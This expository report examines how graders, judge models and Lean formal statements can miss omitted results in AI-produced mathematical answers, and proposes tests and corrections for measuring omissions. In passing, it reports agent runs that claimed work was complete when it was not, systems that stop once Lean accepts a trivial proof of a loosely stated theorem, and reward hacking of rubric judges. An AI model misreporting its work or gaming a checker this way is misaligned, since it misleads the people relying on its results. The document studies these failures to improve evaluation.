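Stricter grading can also lead to the rejection of valid proofs, as GPT-5.5 did with 95 proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues. A marking scheme adds to this risk because its author usually works from known solutions, and a student with a new idea may skip a step that earns points. In the workflow by Mahdavi and colleagues, a contradiction with the reference solution also counts as an error. A real contradiction with a correct proof is an error, but a judge could mistake a different definition or construction for a contradiction.

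Ma and colleagues measured how strict instructions affected grading, but not separately for proofs that took a different route from the grading scheme. With strict instructions, o3 scored proofs an average of 0.30 points lower than the experts did, and its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini became more accurate. Perhaps only the strongest of the three could reliably match an unfamiliar argument to the scheme.

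The studies offer several ways to reduce the risk. In the flexible prompt by Ma and colleagues, the judge must match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the checkpoint that serves the same purpose, and may not deduct points for checkpoints that the proof's route doesn't need. Their schemes can also list several routes, and the judge then scores each one separately and keeps the highest total. Mahdavi and colleagues' milestones serve a similar purpose, as does choosing the reference solution closest to the proof.

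After Kong and colleagues trained a judge on additional expert-checked proofs, most of them flawed, it was too strict and accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. To correct this, they added to the training data about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The judge then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, while the share of flawed proofs it rejected fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%. The test had just 94 proofs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

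A grading scheme is less likely to penalize a different approach if it lists required results instead of steps. Suppose the scheme for part (c) gives points for dividing the formula for Sₙ by n and then checking divisibility by 2 and 3. The flawed answer never uses the formula, so a strict judge would give it nothing for (c), although it correctly proves one direction. If the scheme instead lists "every n coprime to 6 divides Sₙ" and "no other n does", the judge can accept any valid proof of the first and report that the second is missing. A list of results doesn't divide up the credit for a single long proof, so a judge that has to give partial credit within one still needs checkpoints.

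## Machine-checked proofs that settle less than the question asked

Judge models accept some false steps and reject some valid ones. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid both mistakes because they apply fixed rules to every step. But a checker tests only the theorem written in its language, and that theorem can cover less than the original question.

### What Lean guarantees

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a mathematical proof from about a hundred years ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements that proves the last statement in the list. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B".

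Lean works on the same principle with a richer language. An author, human or model, writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The author can leave a step open with the word `sorry`, but Lean reports this. If the kernel accepts a proof with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, the statement follows from Lean's standard axioms. The main exception is a bug in the kernel, such as the one Lean's developers fixed in 2026. Running a second, independent kernel reduces that risk.

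This guarantee doesn't cover whether the statement matches the question that led someone to write it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, and would reject only a supposed proof of it.

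Buzzard's misstatement is too strong, so people would notice it when every attempt to prove it failed. But an omission makes a statement weaker and usually easier to prove. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every n coprime to 6 divides Sₙ, the sum of the first n squares, without warning that the problem had asked for all n that divide Sₙ.

### Trivial answers to "find" questions

A formal statement can mention every part of a problem and still let the solver avoid answering. The following statement of parts (b) and (c) of the sum-of-squares problem has this flaw.

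```
import Mathlib

def S (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∑ k ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), k ^ 2

theorem part_b : ∃ f : ℕ → ℕ, ∀ n, S n = f n :=
  ⟨S, fun n => rfl⟩

theorem part_c : ∃ A : Set ℕ, ∀ n, n ∈ A ↔ 0 < n ∧ n ∣ S n :=
  ⟨{n | 0 < n ∧ n ∣ S n}, fun n => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The first theorem is that some function f satisfies Sₙ = f(n) for every n. In the proof, f is S itself, so the equation becomes Sₙ = Sₙ. The second theorem is that some set contains exactly the positive n that divide Sₙ, and in the proof that set is defined as the positive n that divide Sₙ. Both proofs are valid, but they contain neither the formula n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 nor the condition "coprime to 6".

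The condition 0 < n matters for the same reason as in Buzzard's example. S₀ = 0, and in Lean 0 divides 0, so without this condition the set would include 0 and the expected answer, "coprime to 6", would be wrong.

Loopholes like these matter in practice because some AI systems stop when Lean accepts a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a basic agent that alternates between writing proofs and checking them in Lean. It matched the successes of a more elaborate agent, which resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something could easily find a one-line proof if the statement allows one.

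#### Answer slots

A formal benchmark can make the answer visible with an *answer slot*, a definition that the solver has to fill in. The benchmark fixes the theorem that the answer must satisfy. For (b), the slot is a function called `answer`, and the theorem is that Sₙ = answer(n) for every n. A reader can then look at the slot without reading the proof, but the solver can still fill it with S itself.

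Whether an answer is a closed form depends on how the expression is written, so the grader has to examine the expression itself. Another theorem about the function can't settle this. S and the formula give the same value for every n, so in Lean they are equal as functions, and any property of one is a property of the other. Comparing the submitted function with a reference solution fails for the same reason.

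| Question | What goes in the slot | Trivial answer | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a closed form for Sₙ | A function | S | Allow only n, numerals and listed operations |
| Find the smallest number of tiles | A number | "The smallest number that works" | Allow only a numeral |
| Is the conjecture true? | A statement | The conjecture itself | Replace the slot with two fixed theorems, one for each answer |
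| Find all n that divide Sₙ | A set | The set of n that divide Sₙ | No general rule |

A program can enforce the rule for closed forms, much as Wang and colleagues' fixed list of operations lets a computer score answers. The program also has to look up the definition of every name in the expression, because a solver could define g as S and then answer "g(n)".

The benchmark could instead define a type of expression built from n, rational constants, addition and multiplication, and require one whose value is always Sₙ. This would rule out S itself, which is not an expression of this type. The benchmark must still require the solver to write the expression out. A general theorem shows that summing the values of a polynomial gives another polynomial, so a solver could prove that a suitable expression exists without finding it. Lean would even accept "an expression that exists by this theorem"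 as the answer.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids the answer slot for yes-or-no questions by requiring a model to prove or disprove each of 68 open Erdős conjectures in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This design works only if the question is a definite conjecture.

Classifications are the hardest case. Even if a rule forbids mentioning S in the answer to (c), the solver can write "all n that divide n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6", which only substitutes the formula for S. "All n for which 6 divides (n + 1)(2n + 1)" takes one more step, and "all n coprime to 6" is the expected answer. All three describe the same set, and a person has to decide which is informative enough. If the problem's author knows the set is finite, the slot can require an explicit list. For an open problem, nobody knows in advance what form a good answer will take. For example, Lean would accept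 "all p for which the inequality holds" as an answer to First Proof's Problem 3.

#### Fixing the target first

A solver can also weaken the theorem itself. Tools such as Comparator prevent this with a *challenge file*, which contains the required theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The tool then checks that the solver has proved that exact theorem. Rute (2025) recommends challenge files for open problems because they set one agreed target, but warns that the target may be a wrong translation of the problem.

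In lean-eval, a benchmark on Lean's website, people review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and Comparator checks the solutions. The organisers want problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so the reviewers have little to read.

### OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026

OpenAI's October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems shows how these differences arise in research mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

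These labels make many omissions explicit, which is far better than announcing 372 solutions without qualification. But "special cases" can cover almost all of a problem or almost none of it, so a reader still has to check what each paper leaves open.

#### A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis

One striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

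This excluded a quarter of the strip's width, while earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver. The paper left open whether there are zeros off the centre line in the other three quarters. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x to x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

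Whether the result counts as partial depends on the question. It fully settles the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the term in the paper's file name for the weaker claim that some strip of this kind contains no zeros. As an answer to the original hypothesis, it has an all-parts score of 0, even though specialists regard it as a major theorem.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge soon settled the rest of the question, proving the full hypothesis in November, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof.

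#### Lean code without the main theorem

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and said it would add more later. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean certificates for 42% of the papers, Xena reports at least some Lean code for around 45%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. The counts probably differ because some include unfinished code and OpenAI kept updating the collection.

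A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Buzzard discusses 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the main theorem. Sometimes it proves only intermediate results. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper proves the conjecture with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but not the headline result. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

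A reader therefore has to compare the original problem, the theorem in the paper and the theorem in Lean. Part of the problem can be lost between the first and the second, or between the second and the third. The main theorem of the zeta paper has a Lean proof, but the paper proves less than the Riemann hypothesis. The paper on Lech's conjecture covers the whole problem, but its Lean code does not.

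OpenAI's earlier release, in August, made this comparison easier. It covered ten problems and came before Left to Solve drew public attention to large-scale formal submissions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean certificates and no `sorry`. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an accompanying file listed twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem, its location and the axioms it used. Someone checking the translation could therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

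#### Withdrawals, repairs and later checks

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's revision history listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones by October 10. They consider repairs normal in research mathematics. Buzzard also mentions three retractions, which he attributes to a sign error. None of those papers had Lean code.

That is weaker evidence for the value of Lean than it may seem. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so if a single error caused all three retractions, there was about a 55% chance that it would fall among those papers anyway. The better argument for Lean is that it would reject a proof broken by a sign error. The retractions also concern errors rather than omissions.

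Checks of coverage progressed more slowly. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. On November 12, Buzzard wrote that people had still not tested this systematically, though he had no reason to expect the tests to fail.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different concern in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, which examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the Lean theorem states the result correctly, the result is proved whichever argument the code follows. But if the two proofs differ, Lean's acceptance doesn't support the written argument, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse its steps.

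Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This rules out a program that translates all mathematical texts faithfully, though it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

### Left to Solve

The website Left to Solve relies much more on Lean. It invites people to point their AI agents at open problems and says that "a proof checker, not a person" decides what counts. In late November 2026, its home page listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a Lean statement. It also listed 1,986 known results without a Lean proof.

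At that point, agents had submitted 520 proofs since midnight, and Lean had accepted 357 of them, or 69%. That was not a success rate on open problems, because the same page reported that none had been solved and that the site's 368 accepted proofs were mostly of known results.

On November 29, however, Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили платформу Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. задач* (2026) reported verified solutions to almost 2,000 problems, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* later gave a higher figure. At several hundred accepted proofs a day, the site would have reached such totals within about a week, so these figures probably counted accepted proofs of every kind, including known results and side questions.

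The site's list of easy targets shows how a valid proof can leave the main question unanswered. One entry says that if P = NP, then every NP-complete language has a certain kind of optimal proof system. The site rates this entry's difficulty at 5 out of 100. A proof would be correct and perhaps useful, but it would not show whether P = NP, which the site rates at 100. An entry can also be a single case of a larger conjecture, such as order 12 in the prime power conjecture about finite projective planes.

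On December 2, Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) stated that thousands of accepted proofs on the site still needed assessment, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong mathematical questions. Its author, Richard DeMillo, who is a critic of relying on machine-checked proofs, gives no count or examples. The claim fits the site's own figures but doesn't give an error rate.

Left to Solve promises contributors that because Lean has checked their proof, "no one can take it away". That is reasonable for the theorem Lean checked, but credit for solving an open problem also depends on whether the Lean statement expresses that problem, which someone can dispute later.

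### Auditing formal statements

To learn what a Lean theorem covers, an auditor can usually skip the proof but needs to read the definitions that the statement uses. The amount of reading varies widely.

| Theorem | What the auditor has to check |
|---|---|
| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines, using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
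| Hodge conjecture, statement only | Over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

The company Axiom produced the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of the definitions were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the classification, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

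This argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. A theorem that every finite simple group is on the list stays true if the list also includes a group that doesn't belong there. A separate theorem has to show that everything on the list is a finite simple group.

Open conjectures lack even this evidence, because nobody has a proof with which to test the statement. For this reason, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean, includes a warning about the accuracy of its translations. An auditor can still test a statement on small cases. Setting a = b = c = 0 exposes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and n = 0 exposes the missing condition in (c). For an answer slot, the auditor can try the trivial answer first. If Lean accepts it, the benchmark needs a rule about the form of the answer.

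Models can do some of this work. The August release labelled its formalisation "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed it but human peer review had not begun. Such reviews deserve some caution, because judge models in other studies were much better at finding wrong content than missing content. A dataset on Hugging Face could help measure this for Lean. It pairs mathematical texts with formal versions and labels each pair "aligned" or "misaligned". One misaligned entry is a theorem about Fourier series that needs its own definition of "strongly piecewise differentiable", so an auditor has to check both the definition and the theorem.

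The quality of formalisation has changed quickly, so old error rates would be a poor guide. Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors". By November, independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's much larger projects.

Buzzard's count of 38 in 290 is the clearest measured rate here, but it covers only code that never states the main theorem. Including code that states the theorem incorrectly could raise the total share of mismatches above 13%. An expert could start auditing the other 252 results by reading a random sample of 50. If none were mismatched, there would be 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the 252 were. The expert should compare each Lean statement with the original problem as well as the paper, because a perfect translation of a special case leaves the rest of the problem open.

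## A test that detects a missing final result

A reader can check an ordinary solution by comparing it with the original problem, as someone auditing a Lean theorem has to do. If the reader follows a fixed procedure, we can also measure how often the procedure fails.

### The procedure

1. List the required results from the problem alone, before reading any answer. Two results are separate if an answer could establish one without the other.
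2. For each result, find the sentence in the delivered answer that states it.
3. Find the argument for that sentence and check it.
4. Give the result one of the five marks below.
5. Report the per-part score and the all-parts score, counting only results marked "established".

The marks are:

- *Established*: the answer states the result and proves or derives it.
- *Stated without support*: the sentence is there, but the argument is missing or relies on a source that doesn't contain it.
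- *Declared missing*: the answer admits the gap.
- *Replaced*: the answer gives a weaker or different statement where the result should be.
- *Absent*: the answer contains none of these.

The marks describe omissions, so the reader should record errors separately. A result with a faulty argument still doesn't count as established.

The list has to come first because an answer can change what a reader expects, as the comments about a bicycle did for the students in the omission-neglect experiment. If an answer reveals a requirement missing from the list, the reader should add it and rescore the earlier answers.

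Here is the procedure applied to the flawed sum-of-squares answer.

| Required result | Sentence that states it | Argument | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Every aₙ is a square | "By induction every aₙ is a square." | Induction | Established |
| (b) A closed form for Sₙ | None, only "Thus Sₙ is the sum of the first n squares." | None | Replaced |
| (c) Every n coprime to 6 divides Sₙ | "Hence every n coprime to 6 has the required property." | Remainders on division by n | Established |
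| (c) No other n divides Sₙ | None | None | Absent |

The scores are 2/4 and 0, as before. Another reader might mark (b) "absent" because the sentence only repeats a definition, but the scores would be the same.

Readers could also disagree in a way that would affect the scores. Suppose (b) gave the correct formula with no derivation. The instruction in the problem is "give a closed form", so one reader could accept the bare formula and another could mark it "stated without support". The list should therefore specify whether each result needs an argument.

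### Benchmarks that score each requirement

Several benchmarks already grade answers against a list of criteria. One of the largest is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how HealthBench scores an answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for all criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the positive points available, with negative scores raised to 0. Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories, two of which are accuracy and completeness. When Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's medical assistant on the 1,000 hardest conversations, it scored 0.73 for accuracy and 0.58 for completeness, its lowest category.

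HealthBench can penalise the same omission twice. In one example, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. They deduct 10 if the assistant never says to call for help. The assistant earned only the 7 points for fluids, for a total of −3 out of 25, which becomes 0. Without the penalty it would have scored 7/25, or 0.28.

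A smaller study shows why accuracy and completeness need separate scores. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, experts rated 69 of 75 answers about rectal prolapse completely accurate and found no substantive factual errors in the rest. But when they checked 50 answers for critical omissions, they found omissions in 6, five of which came from DeepSeek.

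#### Stricter rules in 2026

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) has 791 criteria for 70 workplace questions about spreadsheets and CSV files. Under its all-parts score, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its question. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time.

In 39 of the tasks, some criteria require the answer to include every item in a set, and others forbid extra items. One question asks which codes on a medical form identify patients who have been housebound for over four weeks or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes. All three were correct, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the five missing codes.

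An empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, about a third, because these criteria only forbid something or apply only if the answer includes a certain item. It would still fail every task under the strict rule, since each task has at least one criterion that an empty answer fails. But these criteria would inflate a per-part score, so a list of required results should contain only lines that an empty answer fails.

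*FrontierChallenge* (2026) reports both kinds of score for 97 scientific tasks, each requiring several files or results. The highest average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no system fully completed more than 20 tasks (20.6%). In analytical chemistry, the best average was 87.6, but the best system completed one of the 23 tasks. Of the failed runs that used the Claude Code software, 75.5% ended with a claim that the work was complete.

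The two scores can move in opposite directions. In *CLIMB* (2026), six models questioned simulated patients who had up to four conditions. The more conditions a patient had, the more often the models named at least one of them. But when a patient had four, the models almost never named all four. Telling them the number of conditions didn't close the gap between the two scores.

Other benchmarks use rules that fall between the two scores. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. *KWBench* (2026), a test of office work, gives zero to an answer that fails any mandatory criterion. It argues that a contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed, however good the rest is.

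| Benchmark | Scoring rule | Cost of one missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Weighted share of points, with penalties | Its points, and sometimes a penalty |
| *ClinConsensus* | 1/21 for each criterion from the tenth on | 1/21, or nothing if the answer is already below ten |
| *KWBench* | 0.40 for meeting all mandatory criteria, up to 1 with the optional ones | The whole score if mandatory, otherwise a small part |
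| *GDP.xlsx* | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion | The whole score |

### The deletion test

A list helps only if the grader notices when an item on it is missing from the answer. The *deletion test* measures how often the grader notices. The tester takes solutions that experts have confirmed as complete, removes one final result from each, and mixes the damaged copies with intact solutions. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of damaged copies it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of intact solutions it doesn't flag.

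The tester has to remove every trace of the result. In the complete solution about Sₙ, deleting the formula from (b) is not enough, because (c) begins by dividing that formula by n, and a grader could reasonably give credit for it there. Deleting the proof that no other n works is easier, since nothing later depends on it. The tester should also vary which part is missing, in case the grader reads some parts more carefully than others.

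*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) reports a similar test on four small judge models. Each judge saw worked solutions and had to decide whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented fact. The table shows how many of each kind the judges flagged.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
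| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The largest judge had learned to spot some invented facts but hardly any missing steps. These figures may make the judges look worse than they are, because a reader can often infer a missing step from the rest of a solution. Madiraju points out that passing such a solution is defensible when the judge only has to decide whether the answer follows. The test left the final answers in place, so it doesn't show how often the judges would notice a missing final result.

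Qwen2.5-3B labeled 148 of 150 solutions "VALID", so it was probably accepting almost any solution. To detect a grader like this, the test could include a third group of copies, each with an obvious arithmetic error. If the grader misses those errors too, its problem isn't specific to omissions.

*From Proof to Program* (2025) uses two related designs, which measure missing steps rather than missing results. In one, the researchers randomly removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps from solutions that an automatic scorer had accepted, then ran the scorer on them again. In the other, GPT-5 split a reference solution into its smallest steps and listed those missing from a model's answer.

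A grader that notices when the final result is missing may not notice when a true but weaker statement has replaced it. Testing the grader on a second set of damaged copies, made with such replacements, and reporting its sensitivity for each set would show whether it has this weakness.

### The separate-parts test

The deletion test measures the grader, while the *separate-parts test* helps explain why the model's answer lacks a result. In this test, the model receives the whole problem and also receives each part alone in a new conversation. If it establishes a result only when asked for that result alone, it was able to establish the result but left it out of its answer to the whole problem.

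Here are invented numbers for the last required result in each of 100 problems.

| | Established in the full answer | Missing from the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Established alone | 57 | 23 |
| Missing alone | 3 | 17 |

The full answers lack 40 results, and the model can produce 23 of them when asked separately. The other 17 look like inability.

Some of the 23 cases could be due to chance, because models give different answers on different runs. But chance should produce about as many cases in the opposite direction, and there are only three. If asking for everything together made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The net loss from asking for everything together is 20 results per 100 problems.

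The tester should use one attempt for each condition, or average over several, and not count the best of several attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains that counting the best attempt can create a difference between conditions even when the model performs equally well in both. Suppose a model solves each of two parts half the time, independently, whether they appear alone or together. In a single attempt, it solves both with probability 1/4 in either condition. With four attempts at each part alone, the probability of solving each part at least once is (1 − 0.5⁴)² ≈ 88%. With four attempts at the parts together, the probability that at least one answer solves both is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

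Earlier experiments compared asking independent questions separately with asking them together. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) comes closer to a problem with several required results because its multiple-choice questions have more than one correct option. Splitting each question into separate single-answer questions increased three models' rate of fully correct answers by 12.53%. Telling the models to examine each option individually didn't help.

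With proofs, the separate question must not reveal the answer. For example, "Prove that only the n coprime to 6 divide Sₙ" gives the model the classification. It is better to ask the original part (c) alone, supply any earlier result it needs, and mark both halves.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) varies the supplied material instead of the question. It asks three-part questions about topics such as student visas and provides reference material for one, two or all three parts. Across its 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and omits 40. A grader therefore knows in advance which parts the model can answer from the material and which parts it should say are not covered. The partial material also contains tempting hints about the parts it doesn't cover. A similar test would work for mathematics, with a lemma supplied for some parts and withheld for others.

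### The follow-up test

In the *follow-up test*, the user continues the original conversation and asks only for the missing result, for example "What is a closed form for Sₙ?" The test takes little effort and needs no special software. There seem to be no published studies of it as a test for omissions.

If the model immediately gives a correct formula with a derivation, it was able to supply the result. But it may have found the formula only after the question pointed to the gap. A more neutral question, such as "Does your answer cover everything the problem requires?", tests whether the model can detect the gap without that help. The tester should also put this question to models whose answers are complete, because otherwise a model that always adds something will seem able to detect gaps.

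Madiraju found that Gemma-4-E2B pointed out a missing fact in 86.7% of word problems when the question asked for that fact, but in only 48.7% when the question stated an invented value for it. So a follow-up that begins "Using the formula you proved in (b)" could lead a model to answer as if it had proved one.

Together, the separate-parts and follow-up tests suggest different explanations for a result that the full answer lacks.

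| Alone | After the follow-up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Established | The model left out a result it could supply |
| Established | Missing | Its earlier answer is getting in the way |
| Missing | Established | The rest of the problem, or the hint, helps |
| Missing | Missing | The model can't do this part |

A single run of each test is weak evidence for any of these, so the tester should repeat them.

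### Correcting the omission rate

A grader that misses omissions and raises false alarms will report the wrong omission rate, but the deletion test provides what is needed to correct it. Let r be the true share of answers with an omission, and let f be the share that the grader flags. The flags consist of the incomplete answers it catches and the complete answers it flags by mistake:

f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

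Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A grader flags 60 of 100 solutions with a deletion and 5 of 100 intact ones, so its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.95. If it then flags 9% of new answers, the corrected omission rate is

r = (0.09 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04/0.55 ≈ 7%.

The numerator subtracts the 5% flag rate that would occur even if every answer were complete. The denominator is needed because each additional percentage point of incomplete answers raises the flag rate by only 0.55 points.

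Of 1,000 new answers, about 73 would be incomplete, and the grader would catch 44 of them. It would also flag 46 of the 927 complete answers, for a total of 90 flags. The corrected rate is close to the raw 9% only because the 29 missed omissions partly offset the 46 false alarms. The formula also doesn't identify which 44 of the 90 flags are right.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judge models. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers instead of the share with a fault, so their sensitivity is the specificity here and vice versa.

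They also give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the deletion test and the new answers. For the invented example with 1,000 new answers, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 14%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only 5 false alarms in 100 intact solutions. Checking 1,000 intact solutions instead, with the same false-alarm rate, would narrow the interval to about 3–12%. If the tester can make only 200 checks, their rule for dividing them gives about 156 intact solutions and 44 damaged ones, although it assumes a more accurate grader than this one.

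#### When the correction fails

The formula is useless if the grader flags complete and incomplete answers at nearly the same rate. For Gemma-4-26B in Madiraju's test, the two rates were 2.0% and 4.7%, so the denominator would be 0.027, and a change of one percentage point in the flag rate would change the estimate by 37 points. If a grader flags new answers at a rate below its false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative omission rate, which the tester has to report as 0.

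The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on new answers as in the deletion test. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the share of incomplete answers can differ between the two sets without causing bias. But real omissions may be harder to notice than deletions, since a model that can't work out a result can still write an answer that reads smoothly without it. If the hypothetical grader caught only 30% of real omissions, the corrected rate would be 0.04/0.25 = 16% instead of 7%.

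Comparing two models is riskier. Suppose model A leaves something out of 10% of its answers and model B leaves something out of 12%, but the grader catches only 30% of B's omissions because B's writing is more polished. With the same false-alarm rate for both, the grader flags 10.5% of A's answers and 8.0% of B's. Applying the original sensitivity of 0.60 to both gives estimated omission rates of 10% for A and about 5.5% for B, so B appears better even though it omits something more often.

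*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 1.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. A sum of 1 would mean that the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. It is safest to run the deletion test on complete solutions from each model being compared.

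### Costs and failures of scoring by list

#### Disputed lists

Writing a good list takes experts time. Zheng and colleagues needed 141 physicians to build their 2,500 cases, and Garre and colleagues put every task through three rounds of review. A list for one mathematics problem may take only minutes, but two people should write it independently and resolve any disagreements before they see an answer.

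Experts can also ask for more than anyone would normally provide. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases, their answers met an average of only 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which is why the threshold is ten. The physicians may have written briefly and left out what they considered obvious. Either way, most of the criteria describe a thorough answer rather than the minimum a case requires.

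*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports on everyday questions, handles this by labelling each of its 4,014 criteria as either stated or only implied in the request, and as either a "must have" or a "nice to have". For a mathematics problem, the list could quote the words each requirement is based on. A grader could then report one score for the stated requirements and another that includes the implied ones, such as a derivation of the formula in (b).

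An unweighted list of criteria could also reward an answer for its easiest parts. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested three models on five difficult clinical cases with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, and 55 of the 108 critical criteria were not met by any model. A single case accounts for 33 of those 55, and the researchers kept only cases on which models did badly, so the percentages don't describe medical answers in general.

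#### Judges that match keywords

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a judge model judged a criterion met and three stronger models all judged it unmet. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In 21.1%, the answer addressed the right topic without meeting the criterion, and in 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer did not make.

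Each of these mistakes could raise the score of the flawed sum-of-squares answer. A judge with the single criterion "finds all n that divide Sₙ" might give it credit for proving only one direction. Listing the two directions as separate criteria prevents this, and requiring the judge to quote the sentence that states each result makes it harder to credit a result the answer only implies. Even with both rules, a judge could quote an irrelevant sentence that contains the right words. The deletion test can check for this with decoys, such as a copy in which (b) says "the closed form for Sₙ is well known" but gives no formula.

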